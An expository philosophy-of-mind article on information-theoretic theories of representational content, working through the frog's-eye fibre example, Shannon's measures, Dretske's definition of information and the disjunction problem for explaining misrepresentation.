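# Correlation and content: information-theoretic accounts of representation in brains and neural networks

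## Signals, information and what it is to be about something

A representation, as philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word, is an internal state of an animal or a machine that stands for something, usually something outside it. Neuroscientists say that cells in the visual system represent edges and cells in the hippocampus represent places, and researchers describe units and patterns of activation in artificial neural networks the same way. Most such descriptions rest on a correlation, meaning that the state tends to occur when the thing is present and tends not to occur otherwise. Information-theoretic accounts of representation try to explain what a state means in terms of that correlation. They use mathematics from the theory of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948, and many of them develop ideas from the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge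 and the Flow of Information*.

Practice in this area is well ahead of theory. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017) reports that the researchers who responded broadly agreed that nobody has a general theory of neural representation. All but one accepted that it requires two components, one neural and one environmental. It is still an open question what relation must hold between them for the neural component to be about the environmental one.

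### A cell that fires when a fly goes by

A much-discussed example is a cell in the eye of a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested such fibres with spots of light. Lettvin's group also wanted to try things that a frog might eat or flee from, so they placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of the animal's eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over the inner surface.

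The experimenters named one class of fibre net convexity detectors. A fibre of this class responded to a small dark object, especially one that moved in jerks, but not to changes in general illumination or to the straight edge of a large dark object. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. The group said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

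The same paper gives reason to hesitate, because it reports that a frog will leap at any moving thing of about the right size, including a scrap of dangled meat, and will starve among food that keeps still. So the fibre's firing correlates with a nearby fly, but also with food, with anything small and dark that moves, and with a small curved shadow crossing the retina. Which of these does the firing represent, and what fact determines the answer? Lettvin and colleagues' working rule was that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most and should be named after that quality. Applied strictly to their recordings, the rule gives something like "small, dark, convex and moving". Going from that description to "bug" depends on what frogs eat, which no recording from the optic nerve shows.

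The firing is the representation, or vehicle, and what it stands for is its content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mental representation separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what its content is. The frog example mostly raises the second question. Content matters because it determines when a representation is correct. The same firing at dangled meat is a misrepresentation if it means that a fly is there, but correct if it means that something small and dark is moving.

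### Two senses of "mean"

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the problem much of its vocabulary. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) compared "Those spots mean measles" with a remark that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. Nobody can say that the spots meant measles and then add that the patient didn't have measles. But one can say that the rings meant the bus was full and add that it wasn't, since the conductor may have made a mistake. It also makes sense to put the bell's message in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and to say that somebody meant it, or should have, whereas nobody means anything by measles spots. Finally, the first sentence can be restated as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles", but restating the second in the same way changes its meaning.

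Grice called the kind of meaning the spots have natural and the kind the bell has nonnatural. Many writers call the second kind conventional, but Grice resisted that label, arguing that some meaningful gestures follow no convention. The difference that matters for theories of representation is that nonnatural meaning allows for mistakes. On the usual reading of Grice, smoke can naturally mean fire only if there is a fire.

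A neuron's firing doesn't fit neatly into either kind of meaning. It fires because of what reaches it, much as spots come out because of a virus. But to say that the frog's eye was wrong about the meat, we need a kind of meaning that allows error, as the bell's does. Grice's explanation of how meaning can allow error doesn't help here, because it relies on intentions. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends to produce a belief in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Retinal cells have no intentions, and anyone who hopes to explain intentions as a kind of representation can't start by assuming them. Isaac (2017) points out in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that if natural meaning never allows error and the other kind does, this difference is a serious obstacle to building the second out of the first.

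### What a theory of content has to deliver

It helps to think of a theory of content as a procedure that takes facts about a state (what causes it, how often, and what it causes in turn) and assigns the state a content. Several requirements on this output are widely accepted.

A theory of content must allow representations to be wrong. The encyclopedia's example is a scrub jay that experimenters have misled about where its food is. A crude causal theory, on which a state means whatever causes it, doesn't allow for such errors. If flies and pellets both cause the firing, then on this theory the firing means "fly or pellet" and is always true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to the debate that Jerry Fodor started in 1984.

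Content must also have a direction. The word "dog" refers to dogs, but dogs do not refer to the word. The correlation between firing and flies, by contrast, is symmetric. Isaac's related worry is that people credit only some things, such as words and signals, with content, while everything in nature correlates with something. Even with natural signs, the direction seems to depend on who is looking and for what. Smoke is ordinarily a sign of fire, but someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door can take the fire as a sign of smoke and cover their face before opening the door.

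A procedure for assigning content should also give each state only one content or a few, since a list of everything the firing correlates with would be useless. Accounts differ on how strict this requirement should be. *Situated Neural Representations* (2022) defends the relaxed view that we need not choose between "fly", "small dark moving entity" and "food", as long as the labels pick out the same things in the animal's ecological niche. That seems reasonable for a frog in a pond full of flies. It stops working once pellets or dangled meat turn up, because the labels then pick out different things, and which firings count as mistakes depends on the label.

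Finally, a theory should allow a representation to be about something more distant than its immediate cause. Neuroscientists want to say, for example, that activity in the visual area V4 represents the colour of a taxi, not the activity in an earlier visual area that led to it. The theory should even allow representations of things that don't exist, since people believe in tree spirits. This last requirement looks especially hard for correlational theories to meet, because nothing correlates with a tree spirit.

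### Measuring information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to know how fast a noisy channel, such as a telegraph or telephone line, can carry messages. He observed that messages often have meaning, but called these "semantic aspects" "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telephone line doesn't know what people will say on it, so the line has to work for every message that somebody might select. The design therefore depends on the range of possible messages and how probable each one is. Weaver, introducing Shannon's theory in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, concluded that a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. He also warned against inferring from Shannon's point that the engineering is irrelevant to meaning.

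The simplest measure of information is the surprisal of a single event, −log₂ P, where P is the event's probability and the unit is the bit. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, each halving of the probability adds one bit, and the surprisals of independent events add up. In an example from Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a throw of a fair die yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because the six faces are equally likely.

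Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible events, with each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Shannon gives the example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. Coding the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter over a long message, and no code can use fewer.

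To find how much information a noisy line transmits, Shannon subtracts the conditional entropy from the information sent. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about what was sent that remains once the receiver has the signal. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. The conditional entropy is then 81 bits a second, so the line transmits 919. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the output is independent of the input, the line transmits no information, even though about 500 digits a second are still correct by chance.

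A line that flips every digit still carries the full 1,000 bits a second, even though every digit arrives wrong, because anyone who knows about the flipping can undo it. So the amount of information and its correctness are different things, which counts against trying to determine error from the amount.

The quantity in these examples, the entropy of the source minus the conditional entropy, is the mutual information. For a set of states S and a set of responses R:

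I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R) = H(R) − H(R|S)

The two expressions always give the same number, so mutual information has no direction. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain that it appeals to neuroscientists because it captures nonlinear relations and does not require them to assume a model of how stimulus and response are related.

Mutual information is an average over all pairs of states and signals. The quantity for one pair is the pointwise mutual information:

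log₂ [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ]

Pointwise mutual information is positive when the signal makes the state more probable, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the state less probable. Isaac relates that Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park, who did care about meaning, used the same log ratio independently of Shannon to weigh what an intercepted string showed about the settings of the Enigma machine. But this measure has no direction either, because by Bayes' theorem the ratio is the same when state and signal are swapped. A fly therefore carries exactly as much information about a neuron's firing as the firing carries about the fly.

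### The frog's cell in numbers

An invented example shows what we can and can't learn from these measures. A frog has in front of it a fly, a dark pellet of the same size, or neither. One of its cells fires 90% of the time when either object is present and 5% of the time when neither is.

| State | Probability | Chance of firing | Probability given firing | Pointwise mutual information with firing |
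|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.590 | 1.56 bits |
| Dark pellet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.295 | 1.56 bits |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.115 | −2.61 bits |

The cell's overall chance of firing is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305. Of that, 0.18 comes from flies, so the probability of a fly given firing is 0.18/0.305, or 0.590. That is 2.95 times the prior probability of 0.2, and log₂ 2.95 is 1.56. The other rows are calculated the same way.

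The entropy of the invented cell's response is 0.887 bits and its conditional entropy given the state is 0.341 bits, so the mutual information is 0.546 bits. That is fairly high. *Self-Organized Structuring of Recurrent Neuronal Networks for Reliable Information Transmission* (2021) notes that a response with only two values, spike or no spike, can carry at most 1 bit, and reaches that only if the neuron spikes half the time.

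Not every response reduces uncertainty, though. Before the cell responds, the entropy over the three states is 1.157 bits, because "neither" is likely. After the cell fires, the entropy rises to 1.327 bits. An observer then has excellent reason to stop assuming "neither", but is less certain than before about what is out there. The average reduction in uncertainty is still positive because silence is more common than firing and leaves very little doubt that the frog is facing nothing.

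Nothing in the table identifies the fly as what the cell's firing is about. Fly and pellet both score 1.56 bits because the cell fires equally often at both. The fly has the higher value in the fourth column, 0.590 against 0.295, only because flies are twice as common as pellets in the example. If the frog were in a laboratory where those two probabilities were swapped, the pellet would have the higher value, though the cell would be the same and the mutual information would still be 0.546 bits. The mutual information would also stay the same if the cell were rewired to fire whenever it is now silent and to fall silent whenever it now fires.

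Dretske traced the general problem to the difference between how much information a signal carries and what information it carries. Shannon's quantities measure the amount, which can be averaged, but there is no sensible average of the news that one's grandmother had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. Dretske therefore defined information for the individual signal, and required the signal to make the condition certain. By that standard, the invented cell's firing does not even carry the information that something small and dark is present, since 11.5 per cent of firings happen with nothing there.

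Isaac instead treats the whole list of pointwise figures, for every event the signal bears on, as the signal's natural meaning. This makes the relation between signal and content one-way again, because the content is a change in probabilities, which is not itself a signal of anything. But the firing no longer has a single content, and an ordinary false alarm is no longer an error, because the firing shifts the odds by the same amount whether or not a fly is there. Isaac has to look for error in cases where the stable statistics that the theory assumes no longer hold.

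### Information along a chain

A signal from a fly reaches the frog's brain through a series of steps. Light from the fly forms an image on the retina, the image drives the receptors, and the receptors act through connecting cells on the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Those fibres end in a part of the brain called the tectum. A theorem called the data processing inequality applies to any such chain. If a later link depends on the source only through an earlier link, it cannot carry more information about the source than the earlier link does, because it can sharpen, recode or discard what it receives but has no other access to the source. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* (2018) states the theorem for neural responses and adds that even the best possible decoder can do no better with the processed response than with the original.

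Suppose a second invented cell receives input only from the first, and fires with probability 0.9 when the first fires and 0.05 when it doesn't. Its mutual information with the three states is 0.374 bits, compared with 0.546 bits for the first cell. A cell with many inputs can carry more information about the states than any one of them does. The tectum has about 250,000 cells and some 500,000 incoming fibres, and a cell there may well combine several. Such a cell can carry no more information about the states than its input fibres carry together.

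Losing information is often useful. The convexity fibres discard nearly everything in the photograph of grass and flowers. Lettvin and colleagues compare the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports to a weather station. He responds to a distribution of light, but he reports clouds rather than points of light. The receptors carry more information about the scene than the fibre does, but the fibre is the one people would think of calling a bug perceiver.

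The inequality also applies to descriptions of the stimulus. Replacing the full stimulus with a single feature cannot add information about the spikes, and it loses none if the neuron is sensitive only to that feature. *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses* (2013) turns this into a method in which the experimenter searches for the feature that preserves the most information. In the frog example, merging fly and pellet into "something small and dark" loses no information, so the figure stays at 0.546 bits. Sorting the world into fly and no fly leaves 0.293 bits, and sorting it into pellet and no pellet leaves 0.127.

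Because mutual information is symmetric, the limit also applies when the chain is traced back from the cell. The cell's firing must carry at least as much information about the image on the retina as about the fly that cast it. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, the retinal image would therefore be favoured over the small dark thing, and the small dark thing over the fly, except where they tied.

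## Dretske's definition of the information a signal carries

Dretske's definition does not rank the candidates for what a state represents by how many bits it carries about each. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and again in the *Précis* two years later, Dretske set a standard that a signal either meets or fails. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if both of these conditions hold:

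P(s is F | r and k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

The vertical bar means "given", s stands for a particular thing at the source, such as a car's tank, and F stands for a property it might have, such as containing fuel. The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if the probability that the tank contains some fuel, given the needle's position, is 1.

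The first condition rules out false alarms but allows misses. If a cell fires at only half of the flies that pass and never fires at anything else, each firing still carries the information that a fly is there. Under the second condition, a signal can't carry the information that something is so if that was already certain before the signal arrived, so no signal carries the information that seven is a prime number.

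The information a signal carries depends on k, the receiver's prior knowledge. Suppose a chess player is told that the knight the opponent just moved did not go to a certain square. If the player knows that the opponent's own pieces block all but one of the other squares the knight could reach, the message carries the information that the knight is on that one. For a player who doesn't know this, the same message carries only the information that the knight is not on the square mentioned. Dretske considered this dependence on k a minor concession, because the receiver got the prior knowledge from earlier signals, and the definition applies to those too.

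Dretske's definition requires a signal to carry the right information as well as enough of it. Suppose an object is equally likely to be red or blue, and equally likely to be square or round, with colour and shape independent. A signal that identifies only the shape carries one bit, as much as the object's being red would generate, but it does not indicate whether the object is red.

### Why the probability has to be 1

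Dretske gave three arguments against setting the required probability below 1, even though 0.9 or 0.99 might seem more sensible because most real signals are noisy.

One argument is that, with a standard below 1, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is F and G. Suppose the standard were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G. If F and G are independent given the signal, the probability that s is both is only 0.83.

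Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, makes the same point with a scratch-card lottery. Suppose one ticket in a thousand wins, and the probability required for information is 0.99. Anyone who buys a losing ticket already has the information that it will lose, since the probability of that is 0.999, so scratching it would tell them nothing new. But someone who buys twenty losing tickets has this information about each ticket and lacks the information that all twenty will lose, because the probability of that is only 0.98.

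Dretske's second argument rests on his xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A reader should be able to learn what was in the original from a good copy of a good copy. If the required probability is below 1, the principle fails, because small chances of error add up along the chain. Chater gives the example of a row of dominoes in which each has a 0.99 chance of knocking over the next. Once the first has fallen, the seventieth has about an even chance of falling. If the required probability were 0.95, each fall would carry the information that the next domino will fall, but the first fall would not carry the information that the seventieth will.

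The remaining argument is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. Dretske imagines a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Somebody who draws a ball without looking can't know that it is red, although the probability is 0.94. Because Dretske wanted information to be what makes knowledge possible, he concluded that the person doesn't have the information that the ball is red either.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary printed alongside the *Précis*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected the requirement. He called the failure with conjunctions "a standard and acceptable fact about probability". People rightly trust a conclusion less when it depends on many uncertain premises. He also accepted the failure of the xerox principle, because he expected information to decay as people copy it. He added that no particle counter in a complicated experiment is perfectly efficient,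 and he thought it absurd to conclude, as Dretske's standard requires, that its clicks carry no information about the particles. Dretske had also written that an attendant who consults a boiler's gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads, and that this is why physicists report measurements with standard errors.

Suppes is right that evidence weakens along a noisy chain, as the data processing inequality leads us to expect. But Dretske wanted something that a sentence can express, and sentences combine. Someone told that the ball is red and that it is heavy has been told that it is red and heavy. Suppes doesn't explain in his reply which sentence expresses what a noisy signal carries. The argument from the bag of balls seems weaker for present purposes. It shows at most that knowledge requires certainty, and a cell might represent a fly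 even if the frog doesn't know one is there.

### Laws, coincidences and nested information

When a telephone rings, the ringing carries the information that somebody has dialled its number. It doesn't carry the information that a telephone across town is ringing, even if that one is ringing too. Dretske extends the example by supposing that whenever C dials D's number, A happens to dial B's. The ringing of D's telephone still carries no information about A, because the two calls are independent and coincide only by accident.

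For Dretske, a signal carries information about a condition only if it depends on that condition in a lawful way. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information about that room only. It would not read 72 unless its own room were at that temperature, but the other room could cool down without affecting the reading. In another of Dretske's cases, all of Herman's children have measles by coincidence, so the fact that Alice is one of his children does not carry the information that she has measles. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* notes that the case needs careful wording, since the probability that Alice has measles, given that she has measles, is trivially 1. The relevant condition is just that she is Herman's child.

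Because the definition relies on laws, a signal can correlate with a property without carrying information about it. Suppose that every sphere in some region is made of plastic, but only by accident. A neural state can then carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Dretske saw this as a first trace of what philosophers call intentionality, since a person can likewise believe that something is spherical without believing that it is plastic. But if a law of nature ties two properties together, a signal that carries information about one may unavoidably carry information about the other.

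In this sense, a signal carries the information that s is F only if s is F. Dretske thought false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. This requirement makes carrying information much like Grice's natural meaning.

Under Dretske's definition, a signal carries many pieces of information at once. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. Dretske describes the further pieces of information as nested in the first. A theory of representation therefore needs something beyond this definition to choose which piece is the representation's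 content.

### Which possibilities count

A fuel gauge can stick and its spring can weaken. If every such possibility counts, the needle's position never makes anything certain. Dretske answered that every calculation of information holds fixed some conditions, which he called channel conditions. An engineer who describes an instrument as noiseless ignores the chance that its spring will suddenly behave like putty, just as people call a refrigerator empty although it contains air. The calculation sets the probability of such a failure at 0, which lets an ordinary gauge meet the standard of certainty.

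A relevant possibility counts even if it is unlikely. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door doesn't get the information that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin, Johnny, even when Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Dretske admitted that the choice of relevant possibilities has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element". This weakens his argument from the bag of balls, since he objected to a lower threshold because any choice of one would be arbitrary.

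Chater goes further, arguing that information is always relative to a chosen description of the source and the receiver. In one of his examples, a crowd groans when a British gymnast falls off the bar. If the description includes only falls and groans, a groan carries the information that the gymnast fell. If it also includes a scoreboard that causes a fifth of the groans, a groan no longer carries that information. Chater thinks that Dretske overlooked how much the information in a signal depends on the choice of description.

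Treating the channel conditions as fixed also has an odd consequence. If the probability that the gauge is stuck is 0 before anyone looks, the needle can't carry the information that the gauge isn't stuck, because that is already certain. So the needle can carry the information that there is fuel in the tank without carrying the information that the tank isn't both empty and connected to a stuck gauge, although the first claim entails the second. Dretske accepted results like this. In his best-known example, a visitor to a zoo can learn that an animal is a zebra without learning that it isn't a cleverly painted mule.

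The invented frog cell shows how much the information a signal carries can depend on the surroundings. Suppose the cell fires at 90% of flies and pellets and no longer fires when neither is present. Its firing then carries the information that something small and dark is present, but not that a fly is present, because a third of the firings are at pellets. In a pond with no pellets, the same firing would carry the information that a fly is present, though nothing inside the frog would be different.

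### Probabilities or counterfactuals

Another of the 1983 commentators, the philosopher Barry Loewer, objected that no standard interpretation of probability suits Dretske's purposes. If a probability is a relative frequency, the probability of measles among Herman's children is 1, and the coincidence counts as information after all. If it is a propensity, meaning the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, it seems to run in the wrong direction. Fuel in the tank tends to raise the needle, but the definition needs the probability of fuel given a raised needle, and a raised needle has no tendency to put fuel in the tank. If probabilities are degrees of belief, information depends on believers, but Dretske hoped to use information to explain belief.

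Elsewhere in the book, Dretske explained a probability of 1 as a lawful regularity that prevents r from occurring when s is not F. This rules out the coincidences, but the law then determines whether r carries the information, and the probability of 1 only indicates that such a law exists. Chater concludes that the link between Dretske's account and Shannon's theory is tenuous, and restates the account in propositional logic.

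Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed to do without probabilities. On their view, a signal carries the information that s is F when it is nontrivially true that the signal would not have occurred if s had not been F. This also removes k, so information no longer depends on what anybody knows. An ordinary gauge meets this condition because the needle would have been at the bottom if the tank had been empty, even if the gauge would have stuck in some far-fetched situation. Cohen and Meskin can therefore allow some uncertainty that Dretske had to exclude by fixing the channel conditions.

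Andrea Scarantino regards this as a step backwards, and argues from a shell game that Dretske had used. A peanut is under one of four shells. An investigator who has already found shells 1 and 2 empty turns over shell 3, finds it empty too, and learns that the peanut is under shell 4. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it would not necessarily have been under shell 3, since it could just as easily have been under shell 1 or 2. So on the counterfactual account, the look under shell 3 seems to carry no information about shell 4, even though the investigator has plainly learned something. Scarantino adds that the account doesn't explain what would determine whether the counterfactual is true. Cohen and Meskin hold instead that the look under shell 3 carries the same information for everyone, and that the investigator's knowledge comes partly from the earlier looks.

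Hilmi Demir found a stranger result, which follows from the usual theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, "if A were not so, B would not be so" is true when, among the situations where A is false, B is also false in those most like the actual one. Consider the claim that there is fuel in the tank and the Moon exists. In the most similar situations where this claim is false, the tank is empty and the needle is down. So the raised needle carries the information that there is fuel and a Moon. Yet it doesn't carry the information that there is a Moon, since without one the needle would still be up. Dretske rejected lower thresholds because they let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Letting a signal carry a conjunction without carrying one of its parts seems no better.

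Other authors have kept probabilities but dropped the requirement of certainty. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* compares several of these theories and distinguishes two things "correlation" can mean: how often the condition holds when the signal occurs, and whether the signal makes the condition more probable. If a condition holds 70% of the time whether or not the signal occurs, the two often coincide, but the signal doesn't make the condition more probable.

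Nicholas Shea's version requires the signal to raise the probability that s is F, and requires an underlying reason why it does. Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini also require a rise in probability, but they take the signal to carry the information that s is *probably* F. These theories fit noisy cells much better than Dretske's does, but they are also much less selective. In the original frog example, firing raises the probability of both a fly and a pellet, so it carries information about both, and the theories don't settle which one it represents.

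### From information to the content of a belief

To pick out a single content from the many nested pieces of information a signal carries, Dretske looked at how the signal encodes them. *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske 1981), a reprinted part of the book, gives the engineering terms "analog" and "digital" a new use. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If it also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form.

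The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the information that there is coffee in the cup in digital form, because it gives no further detail about the cup. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the shape and colour of the cup. The photograph carries some information in digital form too, but expressing it would take an enormously long sentence. The information that any signal carries in digital form is the most specific information it carries about s.

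Dretske shows how a mechanism can convert information from analog to digital form. A speedometer registers a car's speed as one of 100 equally likely values, from 0 to 99 miles an hour, so each reading carries about 6.6 bits. A converter then sounds one of four tones to signal when a novice driver should change gear. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49. At 43 miles an hour, the pointer carries the information that the speed is 43, which has nested in it the information that the speed is between 25 and 49. The tone carries only the nested information, which amounts to 2 bits, and carries it in digital form. The converter treats 32 and 43 as the same, and for Dretske, classifying things always involves losing information.

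Dretske describes the step from sense experience to belief in the same terms. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28. The experience holds that information in analog form, along with much else. A belief that something is an apple picks out that one piece of information and leaves out the apple's size, its colour and the orange beside it. A child learning to recognise daffodils may already see them more sharply than a short-sighted teacher does, but the child lacks an internal state that responds to daffodils as such, whatever their size or position.

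The resulting rule assigns a state the most specific information it carries about the object. It assigns "square" rather than "rectangle", and "water" rather than "contains oxygen atoms", though all water contains oxygen atoms. It can't distinguish between properties that go together by law, such as being water and being H₂O, because each is nested in the other. Yet a person can believe that a glass contains water without having any belief about hydrogen.

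The rule also depends on how we describe the source. If we distinguish only the four ranges of speed, the pointer and the tone carry the same information, both in digital form. Chater argues that we can move the boundary between perception and cognition almost at will by changing such descriptions. He also points out that Dretske's definition covers what a signal carries about a given object, but not which object the signal is about. For example, a listener who knows that one of the dogs is asleep, and hears snoring from the next room and somebody whispering "Fido", learns which dog it is.

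For the frog cell without false alarms, the rule gives the content "something small and dark", which in the example amounts to "fly or pellet". The firing is then true whenever it occurs, including when the frog snaps at a pellet. All the information a firing carries is true, so no choice of content from that information can make the firing false. Dretske therefore took the content of a belief from the information that states of its type came to carry during learning, and later appealed to the functions of those states.

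## How an informational state could be false

If a cell's firing means that a fly is present, then the firing is false when a pellet causes it. Informational theories have trouble allowing for this kind of error. Dretske required information to be true, and dropping that requirement would not be enough, because correlation doesn't provide a notion of error either. Fodor (1984) observed in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that correlations can be more or less reliable, but that there is no such thing as a miscorrelation.

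Causal theories face the same difficulty. A picture can resemble a unicorn even though there are no unicorns, but something that doesn't exist can't cause anything. So if a state's content is whatever caused it, that thing was there and the state is true.

One obvious repair lets a state's usual cause fix its content and treats any other cause as a source of error. The frog's cell would mean "fly" because flies usually trigger it, and its firings at pellets would be false. Fodor called occurrences with unusual causes "wild", and argued that a theory based on correlation cannot justify counting them as errors.

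### The disjunction problem

Suppose a state R is usually caused by S and sometimes by T. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone, because "S or T" also covers the cases where T causes R. If a state means whatever it correlates with best, R means "S or T". But then R is true when T causes it, so the supposed error is not an error. Some later theories explicitly make best correlation the rule for what a state means.

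In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor stated the problem for what he called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, illustrates it with a cat, Graycat, that somebody mistakes for a dog. Graycat has triggered the person's mental symbol for dogs, so the crude theory gives us reason to conclude that the symbol meant "dog or Graycat" all along. Calling the mistake a fluke doesn't help, because if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, we arrive at a kind of situation in which Graycat reliably triggers the symbol.

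The same thing happens with the hypothetical frog cell that fires at 90% of flies and pellets and 5% of the time when neither is there.

| Proposed content | Probability given firing | Mutual information between its presence or absence and the cell's response | Firings that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.590 | 0.293 bits | 41.0% |
| Fly or pellet | 0.885 | 0.546 bits | 11.5% |

The probability in the second row is the sum of 0.590 for flies and 0.295 for pellets. "Fly or pellet" also has the higher mutual information, because the cell fires 15.6% of the time when there is no fly but only 5% of the time when there is neither a fly nor a pellet. The pointwise figure is the same for both candidates, since firing multiplies the probability of each by 2.95.

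A high probability given firing is not enough to establish content. "Fly, pellet or neither" has a probability of 1 whether or not the cell fires, so firing carries no information about it. Using mutual information as the test excludes this disjunction, but "fly or pellet" still scores higher than "fly".

Even if the content is "fly or pellet", 11.5% of firings are false. But something causes those firings too, perhaps a passing shadow, and we can repeat Fodor's argument to add shadows to the content. Once we have added every cause, no firing is false.

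Disjunctive contents are not absurd in themselves. The word "jade" applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A cell that meant "fly or pellet" would still be wrong when it fired with neither present. A theory needs a principled reason either to treat the content of "jade" as disjunctive but not that of the frog's cell, or to accept that the cell's content is disjunctive too.

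### Fixing the content during learning

Dretske argued in 1981 that a state's content is determined only by its occurrences during learning. In that period, an animal develops an internal state that responds selectively to the information that something is F. Dretske assumed that special care goes into the learning situation, so that the incoming signals are strong enough to carry this information. Later, signals that don't carry it can trigger the same state. The state keeps the content it acquired during learning, so some of its later occurrences are false. In the *Précis*, Dretske describes false belief as an instance of such a state failing to perform its acquired role of carrying information.

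Suppose a young frog grows up in a pond with flies and no pellets, and its cell never fires when nothing is there. Every firing during this period carries the information that a fly is present, so the cell comes to mean "fly". The adult frog then moves to a pond where flies are twice as common as pellets. A third of the firings there are responses to pellets, and on Dretske's account all of those are false.

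Fodor objected that learning to use a symbol has no definite end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for some time before they settle on the correct use, if they ever do. Many useful distinctions are vague, but the distinction between learning a symbol and using it after learning has to determine which of a person's beliefs are true. We also can't define the end of learning as the point at which the state acquires its content, because, as Cohen points out in *Information and Content*, that would assume what the theory has to explain.

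The account also leaves out states that an animal doesn't learn. If a frog hatches with its fly-detecting cells already wired up, Dretske has no explanation of how their firing could be false. The account also requires learning to be free of error, but Cummins observes that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only error-free training counts as learning, there may be no learning at all. Cohen reports Barry Loewer's objection that a child may learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. During learning, the child's uses of the word carry information about pictures of aardvarks, yet the word is about the animal.

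Fodor's main objection would hold even if the learning period had a sharp end. Pellets trigger the adult frog's cell, and if one had drifted into the first pond, it would presumably have triggered the cell then too. Training therefore connected the cell with flies or pellets, and it was only by luck that no pellet turned up. More training wouldn't solve this. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes Fodor's later statement that a finite period of training always leaves out indefinitely many properties. Any number of disjunctive contents will therefore fit everything that happened during training.

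Dretske could reply that pellets were not a relevant possibility in the first pond, just as a stuck needle is not a relevant possibility for an ordinary fuel gauge. But Fodor points out that Dretske did count possibilities that a learner never met. One example is an imaginary planet that has both H₂O and XYZ, a different substance that looks just like water. Dretske held that someone there who learned the concept of water from XYZ alone would have a concept that covers H₂O as well. By the same reasoning, a few pellets in a corner of the pond that the frog never visits would change the content of its cell from "fly" to "fly or pellet", although every firing would be the same.

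A teacher would have corrected the learner for responding to a pellet but not for responding to a fly. Fodor considers this defence on Dretske's behalf and rejects it because it makes the state's content depend on the teacher's intentions instead of on what the state correlates with. A theory meant to explain how mental states can be about things can't assume a teacher whose mental states are already about things. But correction can also come from the consequences of a response. A pellet doesn't feed a hungry frog, and accounts that derive content from functions use such consequences.

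### Thoughts that other thoughts set off

The appeal to a learning period is one attempt to specify a situation in which only the right cause triggers a state, so that the cause in that situation determines the state's content. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, calls this a type 1 situation. Other theories appeal to normal or ideal conditions, such as good light and a short viewing distance.

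Which conditions are ideal depends on what the state is about. In Cohen's example, looking through a microscope helps someone recognise a paramecium but prevents them from recognising an aardvark. So we would have to know the state's content before we could choose the conditions.

Normal conditions raise a similar problem. In Fodor's example, the diameter of a coin in somebody's pocket varies with the temperature of the air and of the person's body. Nothing makes one of these temperatures the quantity that the coin represents and the other a background condition. We can make that distinction for a thermometer, but only because we know what thermometers are for.

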